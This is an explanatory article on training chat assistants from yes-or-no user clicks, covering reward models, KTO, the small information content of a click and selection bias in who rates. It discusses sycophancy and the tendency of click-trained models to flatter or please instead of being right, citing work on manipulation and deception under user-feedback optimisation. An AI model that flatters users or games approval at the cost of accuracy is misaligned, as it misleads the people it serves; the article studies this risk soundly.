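# The limits of learning from yes-or-no user feedback: little information, noisy judgements and answers that please instead of being right

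## What binary user feedback is and how a model learns from it

Binary user feedback is a yes-or-no rating, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, that a person gives to one response from a chat assistant. Assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large collections of writing. Developers then adjust these models using human judgements of their answers, and a user's click is the cheapest judgement they can get.

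Suppose a user leaves cooked rice on the counter overnight and asks an assistant whether she can still eat it. The assistant tells her to throw it away and adds three paragraphs on bacteria that survive cooking, and she clicks thumbs down.

### What the click records

The developer now has a conversation and one bit of feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a click, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out similar terms. The company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. For training, the developer reduces this data to a triple $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the prompt, including earlier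 turns of the conversation, $y$ is the response, and $o$ is 1 for a positive click and 0 for a negative one.

The triple doesn't record the reason for her rating. She may have found the answer too long, disbelieved it, resented having to give up her dinner, or hit the wrong icon. It also leaves out what answer she would have preferred, which sentence she objected to, and whether she ate the rice anyway and got sick. If she reports a stomach ache in a new chat the next day, the label on the old chat doesn't change.

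The meaning of a zero also varies between products. OpenAI describes only a thumbs-down button in its Playground, a test environment for programmers, so users can't give positive feedback there. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a Meta model on heart reactions and labelled every response without a heart as 0, so a zero in that dataset usually means that the user did nothing.

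### Users and annotators, verdicts and comparisons

Developers also pay people, called annotators, to judge responses under written guidelines. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes these guidelines as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and the vendor settle before collection starts. Users have no guidelines, but they have a stake in the answer and know what they were trying to do. Han and colleagues stress that advantage, arguing that annotators who follow a researcher's rules may not share the priorities of everyday users.

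The user's stake in the answer can also be a drawback. Lambert raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the response. Having someone else judge it might reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A developer can arrange this with hired annotators but not with user clicks, because those always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

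Annotators and users also tend to answer different questions. Annotators mostly compare two responses to the same prompt, and the usual way to turn their choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a quality score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

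When two answers to the same question are compared, only the difference between their scores matters. If people who ask about spoiled food are in a bad mood and mark every answer to the rice question down by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. When they judge a single answer, though, their mood affects the label. A model that learns from single verdicts therefore has to estimate how much of a thumbs down is due to the question and how much to the answer.

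As Lambert points out, the winner of a comparison may still be a bad answer, since it only has to be better than the alternative. A thumbs down can mark an answer as bad without comparing it to another. Paid judgements are not always reliable either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may favour longer responses and reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

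Products sometimes collect comparisons too. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses and asks them to choose one. But Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that comparisons are hard to collect in a working product, because the user has to stop and compare several responses. Users give clicks and likes on a single response during ordinary use.

### Why developers want clicks

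The obvious reason to train on users' clicks is that they cost the developer nothing. Lambert puts a smaller contract for annotators' preference data at about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that free data could allow continuous training, that satisfied users bring in more business, and that individual feedback might make it possible to fit an assistant to each person's tastes.

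Yes-or-no labels are also cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed their training method on the assumption that quantity could make up for the weaker signal. User feedback also suits training because, according to Lambert, preference data works best when it concerns the outputs of the model being trained or a closely related one, and users of a live assistant judge exactly those outputs.

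In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published afterwards, still describes this feedback as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

### The first route: predict the click, then train towards the prediction

The older way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The language model being trained is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. During training, the policy generates many new responses that no user has judged. The developer therefore first trains a second model, the reward model, on past feedback to predict how a person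 would judge a response. Its score is then used in place of a person's judgement.

With clicks, the reward model is a classifier. It outputs $p_\phi(x,y)$, the predicted probability of a positive click, and training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimise the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,o)}\big[\,o \log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-o)\log(1-p_\phi(x,y))\,\big].$$

A confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. If the classifier predicts 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the click is positive and 1.61 when it is negative. If a share $q$ of the clicks on a response is positive, the expected loss is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$, so a well-trained classifier predicts the share of positive clicks. An assistant seldom gives the same long answer twice, so the classifier has to estimate that share by pooling similar prompts and responses.

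The developer wants to know the approval rate, the probability that a response would get a positive judgement if every user judged it. The classifier learns the share of positive judgements among users who clicked. The two numbers are equal only if users who don't click would judge the response the same way as those who do.

Next comes the reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With the click classifier as the only reward, the objective is

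$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained policy writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. A response that is ten times as likely under the trained policy as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to that average. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that response is 0.23, equivalent to 23 percentage points of predicted approval. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

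Without the penalty, the policy can drift to text on which the classifier's predictions are meaningless. Lambert lists the symptoms of this over-optimisation: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. However, the penalty increases with distance from the starting model even when the change is an improvement.

### The second route: train on the labels directly

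Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, does away with the reward model. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. KTO carries that shape over to language models. It starts from two quantities:

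$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big).$$

The implied reward $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely the policy has become to give this response. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy has moved over responses $y'$ in general. Each labelled example then has a value

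$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is positive,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is negative,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable examples.

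Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero and the value of the rice answer, which got a thumbs down, is half of $\lambda_U$. As training makes the answer less likely, $r_\theta$ turns negative, the value rises towards $\lambda_U$ and the loss falls towards zero. This doesn't require anyone to supply a better answer to the same question.

The reference point is meant to discourage crude solutions. A policy could make a well-liked cheerful response more likely by making all cheerful text more likely, but then $z_0$ would rise along with $r_\theta$ and the difference would barely change. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling many fresh responses, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative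 average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. No gradient flows through it, so it affects training only by changing which examples still influence the model. It does seem to help. When they removed it, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

That pull is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so it is strongest near the reference point and weakens on both sides. At $\beta = 0.1$, a positive example whose implied reward is 50 units below $z_0$ has less than 3% of the maximum pull. This can protect the model from a mislabelled response, but it can also prevent the model from ever learning a correct label that is hard to fit.

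The separate weights correct for imbalanced data. If users leave ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, the negative examples would otherwise dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. In the ten-to-one case, setting $\lambda_U = 1$ puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 when avoiding bad output matters more than producing good output, as with toxic language.

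In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe BCO, a close relative of KTO that instead sets the reference point midway between the average implied reward of the positive examples and that of the negative ones. They warn that this estimate can drift towards whichever label is more common in the data, and keep a separate running average for each label to prevent this.

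Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also skips the reward model but needs pairs of responses. On the OpenAssistant dataset, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with KTO on only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. Its answers beat the dataset's reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO with full pairs. The margins of error, about 3.6 points each way, overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods performed about equally, which is still impressive given how much less data KTO used. However, the researchers made the labels by splitting comparisons, marking each winner desirable and each loser undesirable, instead of collecting clicks from users. They call this conversion naive. The result therefore supports the loss function but leaves open whether the verdicts of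 hurried users are as good as the labels in that test. Pairwise training remains the common practice, but KTO is still in use. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write programs.

A single round of KTO trains only on responses that somebody has already judged. Williams and colleagues therefore run it in a loop. They collect conversations between simulated users and the latest policy, train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeat with the new policy. In RLHF, the reward model scores new responses without users, and its scores aren't checked against users' judgements until the next release. With both methods, ratings from some users also affect the answers given to people who never rated a response.

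### Where the click can fail

Both methods treat $o$ as a fact about the response, but the rice answer gives several reasons to doubt that. A thumbs down has the same value whether she objected to the advice or to the three paragraphs on bacteria. There may also be selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people who give feedback, or the occasions on which they give it, differ from the rest. For example, users who read the same advice and simply threw the rice away may have left no click.

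The click itself can also be wrong. Its flip rate is the probability that the recorded click is the opposite of the judgement the user would make with full information and care. Random flips, such as those caused by a slip of the thumb or a hasty reading, partly cancel out over enough clicks, but systematic errors do not. If most people who ask about the rice hope to hear that it is fine, nearly all of them will give the correct answer a thumbs down, and a larger dataset will only strengthen the classifier's prediction that the answer is bad.

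## How little one yes or no tells the model

A developer would learn little from each click even if every click were correct and every kind of user clicked. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides a way to calculate how little.

### The bits in a click

An outcome with probability $P$ carries $-\log_2 P$ bits of information. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10, because a surprising outcome changes an observer's beliefs more than an expected one. Entropy is the average over all possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no signal that is positive with probability $p$, it is

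$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If users approve of half of an assistant's responses, a click carries 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no signal can carry. At 90% approval it carries 0.47 bits, since a developer who always guessed "thumbs up" would be right nine times out of ten. At 99% it carries 0.08 bits, so clicks become less informative as the assistant improves.

Suppose a product's users react to one message in a thousand, roughly the rate at which Meta's users left hearts in the data of Han and colleagues. If the developer records every other message as 0, each message carries about 0.011 bits on average. A million messages then carry at most about 11,400 bits, which is less than 1.5 kilobytes, or about half a page of plain text. The thousand hearts supply most of that, at about 10 bits each. This count also treats silence as feedback. A developer who keeps only thumbs up and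 thumbs down gets at most 1,000 bits from a thousand clicks, and about 470 if nine in ten are positive.

A click's entropy is only an upper limit on the information it carries about the response, because entropy counts everything that makes the click hard to predict, including the user's mood. The information about the response is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the click before the developer looks at the response minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose an assistant gives two different answers to the question about leftover rice, equally often, and 95% of users approve of one and 85% of the other. Overall approval is 90%, so a click has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Once the developer knows which answer the user saw, an average of 0.45 bits remains. The click therefore carries only 0.02 bits of information about the answer, and mistaken clicks would reduce that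 further.

### One verdict on five hundred words

Suppose the rice answer has 500 words in 25 sentences, and all are correct except one, which claims that thorough reheating would have made the rice safe. The user knows this is false and clicks thumbs down. Identifying one sentence out of 25 takes $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ bits, but her click carries at most 1 bit, which records only her verdict on the whole answer. Supplying the correct sentence would take even more bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of ways to adjust language models with less computation, estimates that typical training text carries around 1 bit per token. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write, so a 20-word correction, at roughly 25 tokens, would carry about 25 bits.

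The training algorithm has to do something with the verdict anyway. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. After a response of $T$ tokens, it adjusts the model in the direction

$$\hat{A}_1 g_1 + \hat{A}_2 g_2 + \dots + \hat{A}_T g_T.$$

Here $g_t$ is the change to the model that would make the $t$-th token more likely, and the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. With a single reward $R$ for the whole response, standard methods set $\hat{A}_t$ to $R$ minus a baseline for every token. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) calls this the credit-assignment bottleneck. A thumbs down on the rice answer therefore trains the model against both the reheating claim and the correct advice to throw the rice away.

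Repetition can solve this problem. If the model writes many answers to the same question and the reheating claim appears in half of them, answers with the claim will get fewer approvals. The pushes on the other sentences then roughly cancel, while the pushes against the claim add up. But this takes many judged answers, and the claim has to appear independently of the rest of the text. If the claim always follows a popular paragraph on bacteria, the model can't learn from the clicks how each affected approval.

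Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculated how much the form of feedback affects the difficulty of learning. In their example, an answer has $L$ steps, with $|\mathcal{S}|$ candidates for each, and earns a reward only if every step is right. They measure difficulty roughly as the longest series of attempts in which the earlier feedback never determines the next attempt's reward. The last column below gives the result for five steps with ten candidates each, ignoring constant factors.

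| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
| The correct version of that step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct answer | constant | 1 |

A model that gets only a yes or no is like someone trying to open a five-digit combination lock, where each failure rules out just one combination. If the lock showed which digit was the first wrong one, the person could work out the digits one at a time.

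Training on clicks is more feasible than the first row suggests, because a language model starts with good guesses about which steps are likely and users approve many answers that contain a mistake. However, a thumbs up for a flawed answer also reinforces the flaw.

Written feedback can avoid this bottleneck. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the slow learning to the single-number reward, not to reinforcement learning itself. In its proposed method, the model reads feedback, such as a program's error message, and then recalculates how likely each token in its earlier response is. Training discourages the tokens that have become less likely. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains a model to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would otherwise give only after reading feedback.

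The wording of the feedback still matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), step-by-step comments on a solution concentrated the training correction on the steps that contained errors. Feedback on the solution as a whole spread the correction more widely and partly penalized harmless differences in style. A click gives the model no text to use when rereading its answer.

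### Answers that all pass

A yes-or-no reward also doesn't rank the answers that pass. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that without a KL penalty, a model that always repeats one acceptable answer scores the same as one that keeps the full variety of acceptable answers. With the penalty, the varied model scores higher because it stays closer to the starting model. In practice, though, a limited model may reach a slightly higher pass rate only by losing some of that variety.

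One of Dymetman's examples has five possible answers, three of which pass. One policy keeps those three in nearly the same proportions as the starting model and passes 93% of the time. Another gives the same answer 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. On the objective from the previous section, the varied policy scores higher at $\beta = 0.1$ (0.886 to 0.858), and the repetitive one scores higher at $\beta = 0.05$ (0.919 to 0.908).

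Dymetman's argument concerns automatic checks that always give the same verdict on the same answer. Users disagree, so two decent answers will usually have different approval rates, and a reward model can use those rates to rank them. But an approval rate measures how many users were satisfied, not how much the answer helped them, so an answer that 95% of users find adequate ranks above one that 90% find invaluable.

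### Telling 90% from 92%

Ranking by approval rate also takes a lot of clicks, because decent answers differ by small amounts. Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a new version of an assistant has raised approval from $p_1 = 90\%$ to $p_2 = 92\%$, and shows the old and new versions to separate random groups of users. The usual formula for the number of ratings per version gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.0736)}{0.0004} \approx 3{,}200.$$

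The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (its power). The number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling 90% from 91% takes about 13,500 ratings per version.

Together the two versions need about 6,400 ratings, or 6.4 million messages if users rate one in a thousand. A large service can collect that many ratings for its assistant as a whole, but doing so for a narrow topic is much harder. If one message in ten thousand is about leftover food, the same test on food safety advice needs 64 billion messages. The test needs so many ratings because each one carries so little information. Even if a developer already knows that one version has 90% approval and the other 92%, and only has to find out which is which, the mutual information is less than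 0.001 bits per rating.

Training doesn't require a statistically significant result at every step, and a reward model can combine feedback from related questions. But combining feedback only helps if the qualities users like in other answers also make an answer about rice good.

### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines Lab applied the same kind of counting to reinforcement learning as a whole in a study of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even the smallest standard add-on did as well as training the full model. The lab attributes this to how little information there was to absorb.

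Their argument starts from one episode, which is a complete attempt at a problem plus its reward. The update is a product, $G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}$, where $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that would make this attempt more likely and $\mathrm{Adv}$ is the advantage. The model's own output determines $S$, so $S$ holds no news about the unknown reward function $R$. All the news has to come through the advantage, and therefore

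$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}).$$

If the advantage takes one of $B$ values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$, which is 1 bit for a pass-or-fail reward. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the attempt or the size of the model. One of the lab's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the feedback contained at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which at 1 bit each is about 660 kilobytes.

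The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The paper estimates that pre-training supplies about 3 bits per token for most of the training run. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on long tasks, before it gets its single bit.

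The gap widens on hard problems. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right answer, showing it the answer supplies about 10 bits, while checking one of its attempts supplies 0.011 bits on average, because the attempt will almost certainly fail. However, *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' reactions to the argument, relays Rishabh Agarwal's point that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a common one.

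Thinking Machines Lab adds that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could learn more from each episode. Rewards for partial success could also help, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

All of this concerns rewards that a computer checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Clicks have the advantage that each one covers fewer tokens, since a 500-word chat answer has only about 650. But a program can check as many new attempts as the developer likes, and each check adds new information about what is correct. Although a reward model trained on clicks can also score millions of new responses, everything the policy learns from it about users' judgements comes from the original clicks and from what the models had already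 learned.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Despite these small totals, reinforcement learning on checked answers has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, partly because some bits are more useful than others. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) stresses that for a reinforcement learner, information is a means to reward and not an end in itself. Most of the bits in a page of internet text concern its exact wording, and a model can ignore nearly all of them and still solve equations. The one bit in a pass-or-fail reward, by contrast, indicates whether the model succeeded.

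Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. The reinforcement learning run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time. These 90,000 attempts provided at most 90,000 bits of reward, of which the 13 numbers could store 208.

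Morris and colleagues' proposed explanation is that rewards separate signal from noise. Imitating a worked solution trains the model on every feature of the text, whether or not it matters. With rewards, features that go along with success are reinforced over repeated attempts, and the others average out.

They also suspect that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Several of their results fit this. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and models from Meta's Llama family responded much less than Qwen, which may have seen similar problems in pre-training. In a second set of experiments, with a different training set and prompt format, the same Qwen model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and rose to only 91.8%, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from learning how to present an answer. But the average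 over six mathematics tests in the second experiments still rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, so presentation doesn't explain all of the improvement.

These findings weaken the claim that one bit per episode is too little to train on, but they weaken it less when that bit is a user's click. Repeated attempts average out features that are unrelated to the reward, but clicks reinforce any feature users like, whether or not it makes the answer better. And if a change of style takes so few bits, clicks could make an assistant warmer, longer-winded or more flattering well before they corrected its claim about reheating rice. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics with exact-match rewards, so this point about clicks is an inference from their results.

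### A bare "wrong" against an explanation

A language model can also revise its answer right after reading feedback, so a bare verdict can be compared directly with an explanation. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult user questions, on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, and had another model insert errors into them. One error changed a database command to delete all users instead of only inactive ones. The same model wrote three replies in the style of a hurried user: a bare "Wrong.", a reply that named the problem, and one that gave the fix.

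A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers. Without feedback, the large model fixed 86.3% of the errors and the small one 49.2%. Feedback raised those rates by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| A problem exists | +3.4 | +10.3 |
| What the problem is | +6.3 | +16.7 |
| How to fix it | +9.3 | +31.6 |

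A bare "wrong" thus gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. The effect is clear for the small model but uncertain for the large one, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested each of the two weaker kinds of feedback on only 400 answers. A rough calculation puts the margin of error at three to five points. When the planted error had swapped cause and effect, a bare "wrong" lowered the large model's repair rate by 5.2 points, perhaps because a model told only that something is wrong can change parts that were correct.

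The test probably also overstates how useful a click is. Some of the bare replies contained a hint, since the instructions for writing them suggested "Incomplete." for a missing detail and "Wrong logic." for a reversed condition. More importantly, the researchers didn't train any model and only tested repairs made at the time of answering. A model that reads "wrong" can go back over its answer and look for the mistake, whereas training on a thumbs down makes the whole answer less likely without any such search.

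Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used complaints from real conversations. For these, feedback raised the share of revisions that addressed the complaint from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less reliable because the automatic judge that produced them agreed only weakly with human checkers on this data. The researchers also had to discard about half of the complaints, which a model had classed as personal to the user. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and only later mention that it should be vegan.

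Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found less benefit. They took users' follow-up complaints from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote new answers to the original requests, either from scratch or after reading the complaint, and the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers.

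On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, reading the complaint raised the score in three of four comparisons. Vicuna's score with the WildChat data, for instance, rose from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, reading the complaint lowered the score in all four. Mistral's score with the WildChat data fell the most, from 51.7 to 31.8.

Liu and colleagues also used KTO to train models only on whether each follow-up was positive or negative. Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench, while Mistral improved on MT-Bench and, with one of the two collections, on WildBench. This is a weak test of clicks because the labels were inferred from users' messages. GPT-4o-mini classified the user in each message as pleased, displeased or neither, and it matched human annotators on only 55% of messages when they labelled whole conversations.

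Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that automatic judges miss the corrections. Liu and colleagues had used a reward model to compare the new answers, and on the LMSYS data, answers written with the complaint in view beat answers written from scratch only 19% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this kind of judging on cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the planted error, so a sound judge should always prefer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it in 54.6% of cases for the large model's revisions and about 81% for the small model's. The judge tended to favour better style and formatting over the correction. They suggest that models struggle to recognise the same errors they can't fix unaided, which would explain why the judge did better on the small model's easier cases.

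That explains only part of the earlier result. Even when the reward model in the 2025 study was given the complaint, answers written using the complaint won only 48% of the time. GPT-4 also judged both benchmarks, so a tendency to overlook repairs doesn't easily explain why training on complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may hurt its answers when users have already stated everything they want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit of feedback to carry over to training but have not tested this.

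## Who clicks and who stays silent

The calculations so far treated clicks as a fair sample of users' opinions, but a user's opinion of an answer affects whether she rates it at all. Someone who gets a decent answer about leftover rice will probably close the app, while someone who gets an irritating one may look for the thumbs-down button.

When every response has the same chance of going unrated, statisticians say the ratings are missing completely at random, and the gaps only make the dataset smaller. When that chance depends on what the rating would have been, the ratings are missing not at random. The gaps then also make the dataset misleading, and collecting more clicks doesn't fix that.

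### How satisfied users drop out of the data

Let $q$ be the share of answers that satisfy the user, $r_+$ the probability that a satisfied user clicks, and $r_-$ the probability that a dissatisfied user clicks. If every click matches the user's opinion, the share of positive clicks is

$$p = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}.$$

Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers satisfy the user, and satisfied users click 1% of the time while dissatisfied users click 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the 800 that satisfy the user get 8 thumbs up and the other 200 get 10 thumbs down, so only 44% of the clicks are positive. A million answers would get 8,000 thumbs up and 10,000 thumbs down, which is still 44% positive.

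The formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r_+}{r_-}.$$

The assistant satisfies four users for every one it disappoints, but disappointed users are five times as likely to click, so the developer sees four thumbs up for every five thumbs down.

Few figures have been published on how often users click. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco give a range of 0.5% to 5% for live deployments, well above the rate of Meta's hearts. They also assume that dissatisfied users click more often than satisfied ones.

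Ratings of Anthropic's Claude are mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how assistants can weaken people's own judgement, used 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up. This doesn't show that satisfied users click more readily, because a very good assistant would get mostly positive clicks even if dissatisfied users were more likely to click. If dissatisfied Claude users click five times as readily as satisfied ones, the formula gives a true share of satisfied users of 95%. If both groups click equally often, the share is 80%, and if dissatisfied users click half as readily, it is 66%. The dataset contains only rated conversations, so it can't show which of these is right. Sharma and colleagues suspect that people mostly rate conversations that went very well or very badly.

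The same problem affects trends. Claude's share of positive clicks rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Better models could explain that, but so could a change in who clicks. If the ratio $r_-/r_+$ had roughly halved, the share would have risen by the same amount with no change in quality. The topics of the rated conversations also shifted, with less software development, and Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people were using Claude differently or just rating different conversations.

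### Why the clicks can't reveal the true quality

A developer can count the thumbs up and thumbs down per 1,000 answers. But very different assistants can produce the same counts:

| Good answers | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs up per 1,000 | Thumbs down per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 8 | 10 |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 8 | 10 |

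Morandi and Viswanathan describe this as two equations with three unknowns. Without further assumptions, the counts show only that at least 8 users in 1,000 were satisfied and at least 10 were not, so the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99%. To narrow that range, the developer needs outside knowledge of how readily each group clicks.

The error could be large. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a live deployment in which quality was 34% when measured from clicks and 83% after correction. To explain the whole gap, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. However, the figures come from Gupta and Morandi's earlier *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025), a defensive publication, which makes an invention public so that nobody else can patent it. The 83% is also the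 output of the correction, so it isn't evidence that the correction works.

Morandi and Viswanathan ran a test with a known answer on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored four responses to each prompt. They counted responses that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was 62.5% of them. They then sorted the prompts into 18 topics and simulated users whose click rates varied by topic. The rate for satisfied users was between 2% and 12%. The ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates also varied by topic, up to ten to one.

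The raw share of positive clicks was 26.2%, which is 36 points too low. Counting each topic by its share of the traffic instead of its share of the clicks raised the estimate only to 37.9%. This adjustment corrects for topics that attract more clicks, but within each topic the dissatisfied users still click more. Their own method adds rough prior guesses about the two click rates, and it gave 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. They also varied the largest ratio a topic could have, with these errors in percentage points:

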